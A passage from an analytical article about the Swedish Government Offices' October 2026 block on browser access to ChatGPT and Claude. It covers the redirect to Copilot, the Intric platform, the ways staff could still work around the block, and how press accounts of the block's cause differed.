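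It is also unclear whether the block applies to ministers themselves. Il Post reports that it covers the computers of the prime minister's staff and the ministries' staff. A minister using a Government Offices computer would presumably be blocked too, unless the IT department made an exception. The block should apply to political advisers, because they are employees of the Government Offices. It does not cover the computers of parties' own employees, who work elsewhere.

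### What closed and what stayed open

The block concerned the browser versions of the two chatbots, according to Euronews. An employee who tries to open either of them ends up in Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, Il Post reports. Press accounts of the block give this picture of what staff could reach from a work computer:

| Service | From 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude in the browser | Blocked, with a redirect to Copilot |
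| Microsoft Copilot | Approved, with added safeguards |
| ChatGPT and Claude through an internal AI platform | Open to some of the staff |
| DeepSeek | Already restricted |
| Google's Gemini, Mistral's Le Chat and other chatbots | Unclear |

The last row leaves a large gap, because if the Government Offices blocked only the services that the press named, staff could still open a free account with Google or Mistral. Mistral makes Le Chat, the other chatbot that Kristersson said he used in 2025. Wettercrantz's objection to services without an agreement would apply equally to those accounts. The Government Offices may well have blocked more services than the press reported, since headlines favour well-known names like ChatGPT and Claude over a full list of blocked addresses.

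According to Jørgenrud, the aim was to gather the use of AI in tools that the employer had approved. The redirect fits this aim because it offers the employee a permitted tool. If she saw only an error message, she would still have the same task to do and could use a chatbot on her phone instead. The redirect also comes early enough to help, before she has typed anything.

### How Copilot came to be approved

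The Government Offices authorised Copilot after assessing the risks and adding security measures, according to Il Post. Dolejš orders the events slightly differently, saying they raised Copilot's security after an internal review. Both accounts can be true if they approved the tool, reviewed it in use and then tightened its security. The Government Offices declined to describe the changes, for security reasons. A special agreement between Microsoft and the Swedish side also covers Copilot, according to the Ukrainian newspaper Zakon i Biznes.

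It is unclear which version of Microsoft Copilot the Government Offices approved, which makes the approval hard to judge from outside. Microsoft sells several products under the Copilot name. A simple chat works with what the user pastes in and what it finds on the web, while a more expensive version can also search the user's e-mail, calendar and documents. The more expensive version is more useful in a ministry but also riskier, because it may bring up a document that the employee should never have had access to, a danger IMY warned of in 2025.

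The Government Offices' safeguards might have limited which documents Copilot can search, stopped it from reading the page open in the browser, or kept it from sending search terms to the web. The city of Gothenburg had closed Copilot over such risks, even though it had an agreement with Microsoft. The Government Offices apparently thought they could manage these risks. Without knowing the settings, an outsider cannot tell whether they solved the problem or accepted more risk than Gothenburg would.

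It is also unclear what staff may put into Copilot. A press officer may need help with a speech that the minister will give in public the next day, while a colleague is working on a memorandum covered by secrecy. If the rules treat the two texts differently, employees still have to tell them apart, as eSam asked them to do in 2023. The redirect could mislead them a little, because staff sent to Copilot may conclude that they can paste in anything they would have pasted into ChatGPT.

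On 3 September, less than eight weeks before the block, the government ordered an inquiry into certain legal conditions for using AI and external cloud services, in Regeringskansliet's *En analys av tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen vid myndigheters användning av artificiell intelligens* (2026). As the title indicates, the inquiry is to analyse how the public access principle applies when authorities use AI. The Government Offices approved an external cloud service for their staff without waiting for the findings. That is defensible, since an inquiry usually takes a year or more and the staff were already using chatbots. But the approval rests on the Government Offices' own reading of the law, and a later inquiry or court could read it differently.

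Copilot has long relied largely on models from OpenAI, whose website the Government Offices blocked. An employee who switches from ChatGPT to Copilot may therefore get her answer from a closely related model. Wettercrantz's reason concerned the contract, the settings and the company that receives the text, all of which differ between the two services. It does not imply that ChatGPT gives worse or more dangerous answers.

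### Who made the internal platform

Some staff can still use ChatGPT and Claude through a special platform. TT, citing Ekot, wrote that the Government Offices had developed this platform themselves. InternetUA calls it Intric, and Dolejš writes both that the platform is Intric and that the Government Offices developed it.

Intric, a company founded in 2021, announced on 8 July 2026 that it had won the contract to deliver an AI platform to the Government Offices. IT-Branschen's *Intric Wins Procurement with the Government Offices for Suverän AI Platform* adds that the contract runs for one year and that the parties can extend it for another. About 80 municipalities, authorities and other organisations in the Nordic countries and Germany use the same platform. Intric's own press release is good evidence of the sale but weak evidence of the platform's quality.

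The mistake is understandable, because the contract lets employees build their own AI assistants from the Government Offices' own information, and the IT department may have installed and adapted the platform for them. Someone at the Government Offices could reasonably call the result "our own platform". The Government Offices could in principle also have a second platform that it built itself, but Dolejš and InternetUA both say employees reached ChatGPT and Claude through Intric.

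Buying also fit the government's AI strategy, according to Intric, which had a commercial interest as the seller. The company said the strategy was clear that public bodies should not build AI solutions from scratch. In March 2026 Intric's chief executive, David Wallén, met Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration, to discuss what private suppliers could do.

Intric advertises a platform that runs on Swedish infrastructure and does not depend on foreign cloud services. This is difficult to combine with access to ChatGPT and Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not let customers run the models behind these chatbots on their own machines. A question to Claude has to go to Anthropic or to one of the American cloud companies that offer its models, so some questions can leave the country even if the platform itself is in Sweden.

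The most likely explanation is that the platform offers both kinds of model. IT-Branschen reports that customers can choose among several models and run the platform in a cloud, on their own premises or on a network with no outside connection. The Government Offices' contract includes both a cloud service and an installation on their own premises. They could use Claude for a question about a published EU regulation and a model on their own servers for a draft government decision. Whether they have set it up this way is not public. An installation with no outside connection could not reach Claude, so at least part of what the staff use must have one.

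When a question goes to an outside supplier, the supplier's business terms apply, and the Government Offices can log the request or remove names before sending it. Reports that some staff "keep ChatGPT" are therefore slightly inaccurate. They probably keep access to OpenAI's models through an interface that their employer controls.

It is uncertain how many employees have this access. Dolejš writes as if all of them do, while TT and InternetUA report that only some do, and Zakon i Biznes reports a limited number. TT's version deserves the most weight because it is in Swedish and closest to Ekot. Intric's announcement referred to the Government Offices' employees in general, so the platform may still have been rolling out to more of them in October. Or the Government Offices may reserve the American models for certain jobs, such as programming.

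### Where the block works and where it leaks

An official at a ministry might have an hour to cut a six-page memorandum to two pages for the minister. The memorandum describes how far Sweden can give way in a negotiation over fishing quotas. Until Friday 23 October, she could have pasted it into ChatGPT. On Monday, her computer sends her to Copilot before she has pasted anything. If Copilot produces a usable summary and the rules permit its use for this text, the block has worked as intended, and it can work the same way for colleagues who don't know any secrecy law.

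If Copilot does the job badly, or the rules forbid using it for this memorandum, she can still use her own phone. The reports describe a block only on work computers and do not mention work phones, and an employer does not control a private phone on a private connection. She can photograph the six pages and upload the pictures to the ChatGPT app, which reads text in images. This takes a couple of minutes longer than pasting, which will deter some people. Those who do it anyway may do more harm than before, because a photograph includes the letterhead, the file number and any names in the margin, and the phone may also copy it to a private cloud account.

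She could also e-mail the memorandum to her private address and finish the work at home. That leaves copies in two mail systems as well as at OpenAI. An employer can search for such e-mails more easily than for photographs, but it has to decide to do so.

Before the block, an employee could tell herself that everyone used ChatGPT and nobody minded. Afterwards, she has to work around a barrier that her employer has put up and explained, so she can no longer call it a slip. For most people this probably matters more than the technical obstacle, but it does little to stop someone who has decided that the deadline is more important than the rule.

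Employees could also get around the block by using services that offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under other names and web addresses. A filter that recognises only the two companies' own sites would let these through. The employee's text then passes through one more company, often one the employee knows nothing about. The Government Offices can block these services too, if they find them.

The block also doesn't delete existing chats. An employee who has used a private ChatGPT account for two years may have hundreds of work-related chats in it, and after 26 October she can't open the account from her work computer to delete them. The Government Offices could have asked staff to go through their old chats at home and delete what they should never have typed, keeping anything that counts as an official document. No such request is publicly known. For a ministry, the old chats may be the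 larger risk, since they cover months of work and sit in accounts that may have no protection beyond a private password.

The Government Offices also cannot control what happens to a text they send elsewhere. Ministries constantly exchange drafts with agencies, and an official at an agency without a block could paste one into ChatGPT.

If their network logs each redirect, the Government Offices can count how often staff still try to open the blocked chatbots. Comparing that count with how much staff use Copilot and the platform would give some idea of whether they have accepted the approved tools or are using chatbots on their phones instead.

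### An audit elsewhere becomes the cause

Press accounts differ on what prompted the decision. TT's item of 23 October gives only Wettercrantz's reason. Dolejš, who links to Ekot's article, ends by citing the audit at Trafikverket as another sign that uncontrolled use of AI is risky. Zakon i Biznes, which relays Euronews, reports that Wettercrantz said the Government Offices had taken the decision after the audit.

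Accounts of the block changed as the news spread. On the Monday morning, a Hungarian report, PCWPlus' *A svéd kormányzat blokkolta a ChatGPT-t és a Calude-ot biztonsági okokból*, still attributed the block to a fear that employees might share confidential information with AI models not covered by a proper contract. Around midday, Collins (2026), *ChatGPT and Claude blocked by Swedish government over "problematic" security concerns*, used the word "problematic" in its headline, though other accounts use it about Trafikverket's findings. That evening, Rockweew (2026), *Suécia bane ChatGPT e Claude em computadores do governo*, told Brazilian readers that employees had been caught pasting secret data into chatbots, which makes it sound as if they worked in the ministries.

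By Tuesday, a Turkish news agency report, Anadolu Ajansı's *İsveç'te hükümet çalışanları yapay zeka araçları ChatGPT ve Claude'u kullanmayacak* (2026), had attributed the finding to a statement from the Swedish government, without mentioning Trafikverket. 24 Kanal, which cites Collins's report, describes the data as leaking to servers that the developers do not control. This is nearly the opposite of the actual worry, which was that OpenAI and Anthropic control where the text goes and the Government Offices do not.

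The audit was most likely background in the original reporting. Ekot had surveyed several agencies, which is how TT knew about the Tax Agency and SiS, and an audit at a large agency would fit into that survey. The story also mentions two internal reviews, one of Copilot at the Government Offices and one of AI tools at Trafikverket, which a hurried translator could have merged. Wettercrantz's quoted words are about missing agreements, and Trafikverket is a separate authority with its own staff and systems.

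Wettercrantz may still have named the audit as the cause of the block. It took place early in the same year, and a digitalisation director would have had good reason to be interested in it. Euronews may also have had a comment from him that TT did not. But the claim comes from a report that repeats another report, and a statement that the block came after the audit could easily have been retold as a statement that the audit caused it. A memorandum recording the Government Offices' decision would settle the question, and anyone can request one.

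### A quiet reception

There is little public record of Swedish reactions to the block up to early December 2026. No prominent politician, union or researcher appears to have criticized or defended it in print. By contrast, when Kristersson spoke about his use of chatbots in August 2025, newspapers were full of criticism within two days. The block may have drawn less comment because columnists find an IT setting less interesting than a prime minister's personal habits, and because staff had other tools. Most people may also have found the decision reasonable, but this is a guess.

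An obvious objection, though not one from a well-known critic, is that Copilot is American too, so the redirect moves the text from one company subject to the CLOUD Act to another.

Wallén had made a stricter version of the argument in July, when he announced Intric's contract. He said the Government Offices are responsible for information that cannot be in systems where anyone other than the Swedish state has "technical or legal control". By that standard, neither Copilot nor Claude could be used for such information, even if officials used Claude through Intric's platform. Wallén's interest in selling an alternative to foreign clouds is a reason for caution about his standard but does not refute it. Because Intric is a private company, its product would strictly meet the standard only if the state ran the installation itself.

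The Government Offices do not appear to have answered the objection in public. They could fairly reply that Wettercrantz gave the lack of an agreement as the reason for the block, and that they have one with Microsoft. He did not claim to be protecting Sweden from American law. Blocking one American service while approving another is consistent with that reasoning. The Government Offices could also have approved ChatGPT if they had signed a contract with OpenAI and found the risks acceptable, but they may have preferred to assess and monitor two tools instead of four.

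That reply is adequate for everyday texts, where a contract covers most of what can go wrong. It is much weaker for the memorandum on fishing quotas if the United States ever took an interest in it. For such texts the Government Offices would need a model on servers they control, which the July contract allows. Whether staff must use that model for their most sensitive work would be better evidence of how the Government Offices view American suppliers than the block is.

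The block prompted journalists in Norway to ask whether Norwegian officials may use open AI services on their work computers. The technology site Digi had been trying to find out since late October, and on 6 November Jørgenrud reported that the answer was still unclear.
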